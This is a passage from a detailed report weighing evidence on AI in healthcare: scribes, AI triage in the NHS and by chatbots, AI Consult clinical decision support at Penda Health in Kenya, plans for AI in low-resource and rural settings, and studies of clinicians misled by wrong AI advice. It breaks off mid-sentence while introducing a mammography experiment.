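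That emergency department had the clearest increase in patients, from 9.1 to 10.4 per clinician per shift. The York Health Economics Consortium, which also produced the retracted model of Oxevision's savings, used data from 24 clinicians there to estimate the effect of giving every emergency doctor in England a scribe. It assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients, and calculated 9,259 extra attendances a day and extra capacity worth £659 million a year.

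The daily figure is too high even on the consortium's own assumptions, because it is based on all 11,055 doctors working on the same day. With each doctor working 220 shifts a year, the daily average would be about 5,600. The £659 million was calculated by valuing each extra attendance at its average cost of £323, but the NHS would also have to pay for the nurses, tests and beds that those patients needed. The consortium warned that results from one hospital and a few clinicians may not apply elsewhere.

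More appointments could also undo the relief scribes bring. A clinician in the mental health service worried about having to see patient after patient, because typing notes was also a time to process what each one had said. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a similar warning that health systems which rely on extra visits to pay for scribes risk "squandering the benefits". Employers have some incentive to add appointments, since adopting a scribe brought in about $167 more per clinician each month in Rotenstein and colleagues' study.

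### Effects on patients' health

These trials and evaluations measured clinicians' time and wellbeing, and sometimes patients' satisfaction, but not whether patients recovered better or came to harm. Systematic reviews cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* recommend more evaluation of patient outcomes and the quality of notes, because AI scribes invent and omit content.

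The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event, and Tech Newsday says no patient harm has been reported in Ontario. Neither is very reassuring. UCLA's doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. If one visit in 10,000 led to serious harm, there would still be about a one in five chance of no cases in the trial. Harm could also take longer than the trial's two months to appear. If a scribe puts the wrong drug in a note and this leads another doctor to prescribe it a year later, the mistake may never be traced to the scribe.

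A better safety study would have independent reviewers compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the appointments, and do the same for notes that doctors typed themselves, because doctors also forget things. One London clinician said the scribe had recorded details of a patient's drugs that the clinician had completely forgotten. A scribe that makes some errors could therefore still make records safer if it prevents more errors than it adds.

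Patients might also benefit if letters went out sooner. A clinician in the London emergency department said GPs now often had a letter the next day instead of weeks later, so they could start a prescription or blood test earlier. But the surveys across the London sites found little difference in the share of letters finished by the end of a session, and Great Ormond Street's earlier pilot found no significant change in how long letters took.

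## AI that decides how urgently a patient needs care

Triage is deciding, before any appointment, how soon a patient needs care and who should provide it. Nurses do much of this work. England plans to offer AI triage to all NHS App users by April 2028, and many people already ask chatbots whether they need to see a doctor.

### How nurses triage patients

Triage in British general practice mostly happens by telephone, and nurses do it more often than anyone else (Park, Lee and Wallace, *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, 2025). The nurse first asks about immediate dangers, such as chest pain, heavy bleeding or trouble breathing, then asks when the symptoms started, whether they are getting worse, and what other illnesses the caller has. The nurse also notices if the caller has to stop for breath mid-sentence. The nurse then sends an ambulance, books an appointment or explains how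 to manage at home, and tells the caller which changes to ring back about.

In an emergency department, the triage nurse can also see the patient and measure their pulse, breathing and oxygen level. The nurse then chooses a category that sets how long the patient can safely wait. The Manchester Triage System, which many British hospitals use, has five categories, from immediate treatment to a wait of up to four hours.

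*Under-triage* means judging a patient's need to be less urgent than it is, such as telling a man with a heart attack to take an antacid. *Over-triage* means judging it to be more urgent than it is, such as sending someone with a pulled muscle to hospital. Under-triage is usually more dangerous for the patient, so services tend to err towards over-triage. NHS 111, England's urgent-care phone and online service, follows fixed sequences of questions. It may send people to a higher level of care when it has little information, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an evaluation of AI triage in the NHS.

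### How reducing one error increases the other

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 100 of them need to be seen the same day. The service can set its triage software to be strict, moderate or cautious about who gets a same-day appointment. In this invented example, the strict setting catches 80% of the 100 urgent patients and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. The moderate setting catches 90% and wrongly flags 15%, and the cautious one catches 98% and wrongly flags 40%. Each appointment takes 15 minutes.

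| Setting | Urgent callers told to wait (under-triage) | Other callers given same-day appointments (over-triage) | Same-day appointments needed | Clinicians' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 45 | 125 | 31 |
| Middle | 10 | 135 | 225 | 56 |
| Cautious | 2 | 360 | 458 | 115 |

Moving from the middle setting to the cautious one finds eight more urgent callers but adds 225 unnecessary appointments. A well-staffed service might accept that, but suppose this one has only 240 same-day appointments. That is enough for everyone the middle setting flags, but the cautious setting flags 458 people. If the service fills the appointments in the order people called, about 47 correctly flagged urgent callers will miss out. Including the two the software missed, about 49 urgent patients wait, compared with 10 at the middle setting. When staff are short, a setting that misses fewer urgent callers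 can therefore delay more urgent patients.

More accurate software can reduce both errors at once. Changing the threshold can't.

### The case for AI triage

Patients in England sent GP practices 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, and staffing has not kept up with demand, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care*. Staff still have to read the requests, and a message about chest pain can wait behind twenty for repeat prescriptions. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the registration of a study of triage software called PATCHS, says the ordinary online system can't pick out urgent requests, which may delay care.

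If a practice opens with 200 forms waiting, 20 of them urgent, one clinician who takes three minutes per form needs ten hours to read them all. If the clinician reads them in order of arrival, an urgent patient waits five hours on average. Software with the middle setting from the table would move 45 forms to the front, including 18 of the urgent ones, cutting the average wait for those 18 patients to a little over an hour. The two urgent patients it missed would wait about six hours on average, an hour longer than without the software.

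Under-triage does limited damage in this example because a clinician still reads every form. If the practice let the same software send non-urgent patients away with self-care advice, nobody would read the two forms it had wrongly marked as non-urgent. The same error rate is much more dangerous when the software replaces the clinician than when it sorts forms for one.

Studies that compare AI with a nurse who answers at once also leave out patients who never reach a nurse. A woman with a kidney infection who gives up after forty minutes on hold has had no triage, and she may be in hospital two days later. Even a mediocre program would help her if it told her to be seen that day.

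### AI triage in the NHS App

The NHS sped up the rollout of an AI triage tool called My NHS GP in July 2026, as part of its £10 billion technology programme. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year, according to its *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The tool asks questions that depend on the patient's earlier answers. It then either directs the patient to an option such as a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice, or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise. Patients can still phone their practice.

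Money is one reason for the plan. Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said in March that "the money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs in the old ways, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*.

It is less clear which decisions clinicians will keep. Shaw and colleagues say that final decisions in the NHS's current AI triage remain subject to human review. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope (2026) promise that triage in the app will include clinical review. But they describe an early prototype in which Alex, a fictional 39-year-old former smoker, reports a four-week cough. The app asks him questions and refers him for tests within minutes, and their account mentions no clinician. Neither their article nor the July announcement specifies whether a clinician will check the decision before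 the app sends someone to a pharmacy or advises self-care.

Lynn Woolsey, chief nursing officer of the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), wants a guarantee that a health professional will make the decisions "at key points" in the process. The RCN's *Patient safety must be at heart of NHS technology upgrade* (2026), which reports her demand, does not list those points. The most important one is probably the decision that a patient doesn't need a clinician, because nobody is likely to notice an error after that.

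A service could have a nurse check those decisions and still save time. If the app sent 300 of every 1,000 patients to a pharmacy or self-care, and a nurse spent two minutes reviewing each of those 300 cases, the reviews would take ten hours. Appointments of 15 minutes for the same patients would take 75 hours. The service would save 65 hours, provided its staffing plan included the ten hours of review.

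### Results from English general practice

The main published result for the app's tool is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The shorter phone queue also doesn't show that the tool judged urgency correctly.

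AI triage may not reduce work either. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, a newsletter post by amcunningham72, describes ESTEEM, a 2014 randomised trial of telephone triage in general practice. Triage appeared safe and cost about the same as usual care, but total contacts with patients rose by 33% because many people had a phone call as well as an appointment. AI could avoid some of this increase by asking the questions itself. A practice would have to count all contacts, including those online and by phone, to find out whether it does.

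Groves Medical Centre had more striking results with Rapid Health's Smart Triage tool. Management in Practice, a trade publication for GP practices, reported 47% fewer phone calls at peak hours. GPs' appointments grew from 10 minutes to 15 during the winter, without extra staff. The longer appointments probably helped patients with complicated problems. But a GP who gives each patient 15 minutes sees a third fewer people per hour, so some patients must have seen other staff, looked after themselves or waited. To judge safety, one would need to know where those patients went and whether any became seriously ill.

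The evidence on accuracy is better for a tool called Visiba Triage. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compared its ratings with those of GPs for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments in early 2024. The ratings agreed in 83.7% of cases on a scale with eight levels of urgency. When they differed, the software was more likely to overstate the urgency, and GPs did not reclassify any of its non-urgent cases as emergencies.

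That is encouraging, but 649 patients are too few to rule out rare and serious mistakes. The study also treated the GP's rating as correct, so a case that both the GP and the software misjudged would count as agreement. Patients aged 60 and over were much less satisfied with the tool than younger ones, which matters because older people are more often seriously ill. In a Health Foundation survey, only 49% of respondents said they would use My NHS GP.

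The PATCHS study could help answer the question about delays. According to *'AI Triage Impact' Research Protocol* (2024), some practices already had the AI feature and others were about to get it, so researchers at the University of Manchester could plan a controlled comparison. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation in January 2027, in time to influence the national rollout in 2028 but too late for the first months of expansion.

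### AI beside triage nurses in emergency departments

*Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review, describes two early tests of ChatGPT. In an Italian study with 30 cases, ChatGPT could not use the Manchester Triage System reliably, and the researchers judged it not good enough to replace professional knowledge. In a Turkish study with 50 cases, it did poorly overall but was better at identifying the most urgent patients. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger.

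Both studies used written cases, so the researchers could not measure whether patients recovered or died. A written case also makes the task easier for the software, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A triage nurse has to find those facts herself, for example by noticing that a man who insists he only has indigestion is grey and sweating.

Developers can train software on records of millions of hospital visits to predict, for example, who will be admitted. But admission is an imperfect measure of urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes and may go home the same day, while an older woman with a broken wrist may stay for a week because she can't manage alone. A model trained to predict admission could rank the woman as more urgent.

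A fair trial would show nurses the AI's rating on randomly chosen days and hide it on others. It would compare how long the sickest patients waited for treatment and how many patients in each group died or needed intensive care after a low rating.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Many patients now consult a chatbot before contacting a health service. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026.

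Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health that month, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and had three doctors set the correct level of urgency for each. They entered every case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. In the cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely have managed at home. Making it more cautious would have reduced under-triage and probably increased over-triage.

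The 51.6% comes from two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the chatbot sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in ordinary use, because that depends on which emergencies people have.

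In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health gave too much weight to a reassuring sign, the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. But one version of the case also included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and get rid of extra carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately.

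Irrelevant details also affected ChatGPT Health's answers. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, the tool showed its crisis-line alert in all 16 responses. It showed the alert in none when the same message included laboratory results and vital signs. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, stresses that they tested the tool at one point in time and that updates may change its performance. OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

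### What newer models do with the same cases

OpenAI's objection to the format was reasonable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases understated the urgency. All the errors came from the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms. ChatGPT Health's answers to the same basic versions are the fair comparison, and they were wrong in one case out of four, so these results don't establish a large improvement.

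When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, measured under-triage rose to 50%. But every answer scored as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor soon. When the case was ketoacidosis and no test results were given, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to hospital if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scorers rated that as less urgent than an emergency recommendation. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such answers safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to hospital immediately.

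This is a good reason to distrust the 51.6% figure, but the advice itself may still be a problem. An anxious patient has to read a conditional answer correctly, own a meter and act on the result. *CARE-Bench* includes an example in which GPT-5.5 gives medically relevant advice but sends mixed signals about what to do.

Other tests of recent models find fewer errors, but still some dangerous ones:

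- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and found that the chatbots under-triaged roughly 6% of psychiatric emergencies.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best on triage, but all three under-triaged some cases, particularly acute ones.
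- Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all five emergencies in a set of ten cases, while NHS 111's online service missed one. Five emergencies are too few to show which is safer.

### When people use the chatbots themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three 2024 chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the NHS website. Each person read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they suspected.

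| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot were better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition and about equally good at choosing the level of care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people didn't choose roughly half of those correct suggestions because they had to pick among several possibilities. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and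 the other to lie down in a dark room.

A triage nurse prevents much of the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new hospital outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. My NHS GP also asks follow-up questions, and it directs the patient to one service instead of listing possible illnesses, so it could do better than the chatbots in the trial. Newer general chatbots that ask more questions could also do better.

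Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on a given case did not predict how well real people would do on it, so only a test with real people would show that.

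## AI in clinics that have too few trained clinicians

AI triage in England sorts patients for clinicians who are available but overworked. Sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, and many of its clinics rely on staff with much shorter training than doctors. Supporters of AI argue that in such places it should be compared with the care people get now, not with a good doctor's care.

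### The argument from scarcity

Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and Bill Gates says in *Expanding access to health care through AI* (Gates, 2026) that even the most aggressive hiring and training can't close the gap in the foreseeable future. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while WHO recommends about four, and at the current pace it would take Rwanda 180 years to reach that level.

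If that is right, a program could make mistakes that no competent doctor would make and still save lives. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports an example from Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Mobile clinics screen Sudanese refugees in Chad for tuberculosis, but the camps have no radiologists, so without AI nobody would interpret the scans.

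More often, patients do see a health worker. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, AI could help most by improving the care that clinicians give. The best evidence on whether it does improve care comes from Nairobi.

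### The Penda Health study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year in practice. Penda's record system includes AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o during the study.

When a clinical officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to the next, the software sends the model everything recorded so far, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and of what Penda's clinics can offer. The reply usually arrives within three seconds as one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red marks a serious problem, such as an antibiotic the patient doesn't need. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on, but can still leave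 the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began | Share of visits with an error after coaching began, without AI → with AI |
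|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% | 28% → 19% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 57% → 50% |

The last column is calculated from the published reductions. It suggests that the raters found a treatment error in about half of visits even with AI. The improvement is worthwhile, but most of the errors still occurred with the tool.

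Some of the improvement may also come from fuller notes rather than better care. The raters saw only the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answers would seem to have improved. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

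Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% did not respond to the call.

### How much depended on coaching

In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some training but little encouragement to act on its alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group where the software recorded alerts but didn't show them to clinicians.

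Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without AI. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so comparing the two periods doesn't isolate the effect of coaching.

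In one case from that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts, with advice to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

Acting on alerts may also take time, which short-staffed clinics lack. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. At those lengths, a clinician who worked eight hours without a break could see 29 patients with AI and 37 without. If the other eight went home untreated, fewer errors per visit might not make up for it. The later trial is more reassuring, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

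### A randomised trial in the same network

Agweyu and colleagues tested almost the same tool in all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which patients had been in the AI group, decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unexpected emergency care, or being harmed, such as by a missed diagnosis.

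Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows that patients did better with AI. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

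The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would require about 52,000 patients, according to the standard sample-size formula with the researchers' allowance for patients who share a clinician. Even that smaller fall would matter to a country with millions of clinic visits a year.

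Fewer errors may not reduce failures within two weeks, because someone who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover anyway, and untreated high blood pressure may do no visible damage for years. But this is only a partial explanation, because the trial also found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The clearest gain was in clinicians' records, where reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

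Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the benefit. First, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. When the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, it rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate but only 28% of clinicians' responses to it as justified. Second, the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult for months. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared.

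Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of such tools in use, five of which reported results for patients.

### Horizon1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, an average of $50,000 per clinic. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) says the tools can help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. The programme starts in Rwanda and is due to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

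Horizon1000's progress is hard to judge. Its first phase was meant to support dozens of clinics, according to an article carried by allAfrica. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the project as starting with a pilot and did not give the number of clinics reached.

Results from Penda may not carry over to Rwanda. AI Consult reads what clinicians type, and Penda has kept electronic records since 2017. Until recently, nearly all of Rwanda's primary care facilities worked entirely on paper, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* (2026). Rwanda has extended internet access to about 97% of its people, but Sands warned that many African clinics have no connection and some have no power.

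Rwanda also wants AI to advise its more than 60,000 community health workers. Malaria accounts for about 70% of their cases. These workers could gain more from advice than clinical officers do, but they may also find it harder to recognise a wrong answer. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes a sensible first step, a "silent" trial in Rwanda that assesses an AI assistant without letting it influence care.

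OpenAI promised to learn openly and to measure success by what improves care, but its announcement included no evaluation design. A month later, the Gates Foundation joined Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in a separate $60 million initiative, Evidence for AI in Health. Over three years, the initiative will fund locally led evaluations of AI tools, including their effects on health, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*. At the launch, the Gates Foundation's head of global health, Trevor Mundel, urged donors to take "a reflective and slower approach", Devex reported. That is good advice, but it is in tension with a target of 1,000 clinics by 2028. If Horizon1000 chose at random which clinics got the tools first, it could meet its target and find out whether patients benefit.

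### AI avatars for rural America

Mehmet Oz runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of America's main public health insurance programmes. Early in 2026 he said that AI avatars would be the best way to help some rural communities, and that AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold. According to Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026), the idea is part of a $50 billion rural health plan that includes avatars for basic medical interviews. Oz also suggested that robots could do ultrasound scans in pregnancy. CMS later said he meant extending the reach of licensed clinicians, not replacing them. He has not published a full plan.

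Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, objected to treating rural people "as guinea pigs" and warned of one system for people with resources and another for everyone else. She also pointed out that a nurse's salary stays in the town where the nurse works, while money spent on an AI tool leaves town. Some people defended Oz online, arguing that an avatar is better than nothing.

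States mostly plan to buy AI for routine work. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* found plans for charting, referrals and insurance paperwork, as well as tools that suggest diagnoses or guide ambulance crews. But many states' applications mention tracking only how much people use the AI. Vermont, for example, asks organisations with AI scribes to report how many clinicians and patients they serve, but not how much time the scribes save. There is little published research to make up for this missing data. A review found only 26 studies of AI in rural health care published between 2010 and April 2025, and few of them examined outcomes.

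### When AI is better than nothing

Software can be worse than nothing if it wrongly reassures sick people who would otherwise have found help. In an invented example, 50 people in a remote district are seriously ill, and only ten would travel to hospital without advice. An avatar recognises 80% of serious illnesses, half of the people it newly sends to hospital manage to go, and everyone it wrongly reassures stays at home. As a result, 16 more people get to hospital, and two who would have gone stay at home. In a town where 45 of the 50 would have gone anyway, the same avatar gets two more people to hospital and keeps nine away. A tool that helps in a refugee camp could therefore do harm in rural Nebraska if most seriously ill people there would have gone to hospital without it.

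The argument also assumes that nobody could provide a clinician instead. Gates's figure of 180 years is a projection of past growth, but growth depends on what governments and donors choose to spend. In a country of about 14 million people, that projection means adding roughly 230 health workers a year beyond what population growth requires. Yet Rwanda set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years, and Cullinan reports that it had almost done so after two. Even if that count includes people still in training, the gap looks much less permanent than Gates suggests. Some countries with shortages, such as Ghana, also have unemployed nurses whom they could hire.

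AI need not take much money away from hiring. The model behind AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the trial. For Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that comes to $16,000, enough to hire only a few more clinical officers. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of the record system, the engineers and the coaching, but they are low enough that a clinic can reasonably use AI while its government trains more people.

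Cheaper software might also achieve much of the benefit. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added fixed-rule reminders for common conditions and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. This was not a controlled comparison, and the rules covered few conditions. Still, a health ministry should compare AI with reminders and good supervision as well as with doing nothing.

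The greater risk is that AI becomes a reason to cut or to stop hiring. Horizon1000 began about a year after the United States shut down its foreign aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The Gates Foundation has since committed at least $1 billion to AI over two years, but its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

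The argument that AI is better than no care is weakest when used to defend Oz's avatars. The United States has many licensed nurses who are not working as nurses, and the law that created the rural health fund also cuts federal Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade. Rural hospitals depend heavily on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. A village of 300 people may never support a doctor, and a remote clinician helped by AI could serve it well at night. But where a clinic closes because the government stopped paying for its patients, it is fairer to compare an avatar with that clinic than with no care.

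## What nurses and doctors do when the AI is wrong

Hospitals that use AI often say that a nurse or doctor still makes the final decision. This protects patients only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong AI advice about written or past cases, where no patient could be harmed, and measuring how far they followed it.

### Nurses with misleading risk predictions

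In the experiment closest to ward nursing, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. They published the results in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 and summarised them in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw no AI output, an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

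Participants did well if they were very concerned about patients having emergencies and less concerned about the others. They did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because the percentages measure changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, so the ratings are the same for both groups. A 120% decline reverses it, so participants are slightly more concerned about the patients who are in no danger than about the emergencies.

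The AI did poorly on some cases that participants judged easily on their own. When it gave a misleading prediction on one of these cases, participants consistently got the case wrong too, instead of correcting the AI. Further analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, not that they had stopped trying or knowingly left the decision to the AI.

Adding annotations to the AI's prediction made little difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. A less prominent display might have had less influence.

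Nurses could still do better on average with AI than without it, depending on how often it is badly wrong. At the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, the two would cancel out if the AI were badly wrong in about 36% of cases and very accurate in the rest. An AI that badly misled nurses in only 5% of cases would improve their average judgement considerably. But it would also harm some patients whom the nurses would have judged correctly without it, and the average would not show that harm.

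Most participants were undergraduates, and they saw the patients only as data on a screen. A nurse at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey or struggling for breath, which may give her the confidence to reject a low risk score. The results therefore apply most directly to remote monitoring and to newly qualified staff.

### Doctors with planted errors

Doctors are also vulnerable, even after training in how to use AI. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

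Doctors offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the second group got sound recommendations in half its cases. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the doctors with planted errors scored about 62% on the other three, some 23 points below the first group. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

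*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also had no comparison group of doctors who had not taken the course. The trial shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but the course may have reduced it.

An earlier and better-known experiment, from 2023, tested radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. No such product existed, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

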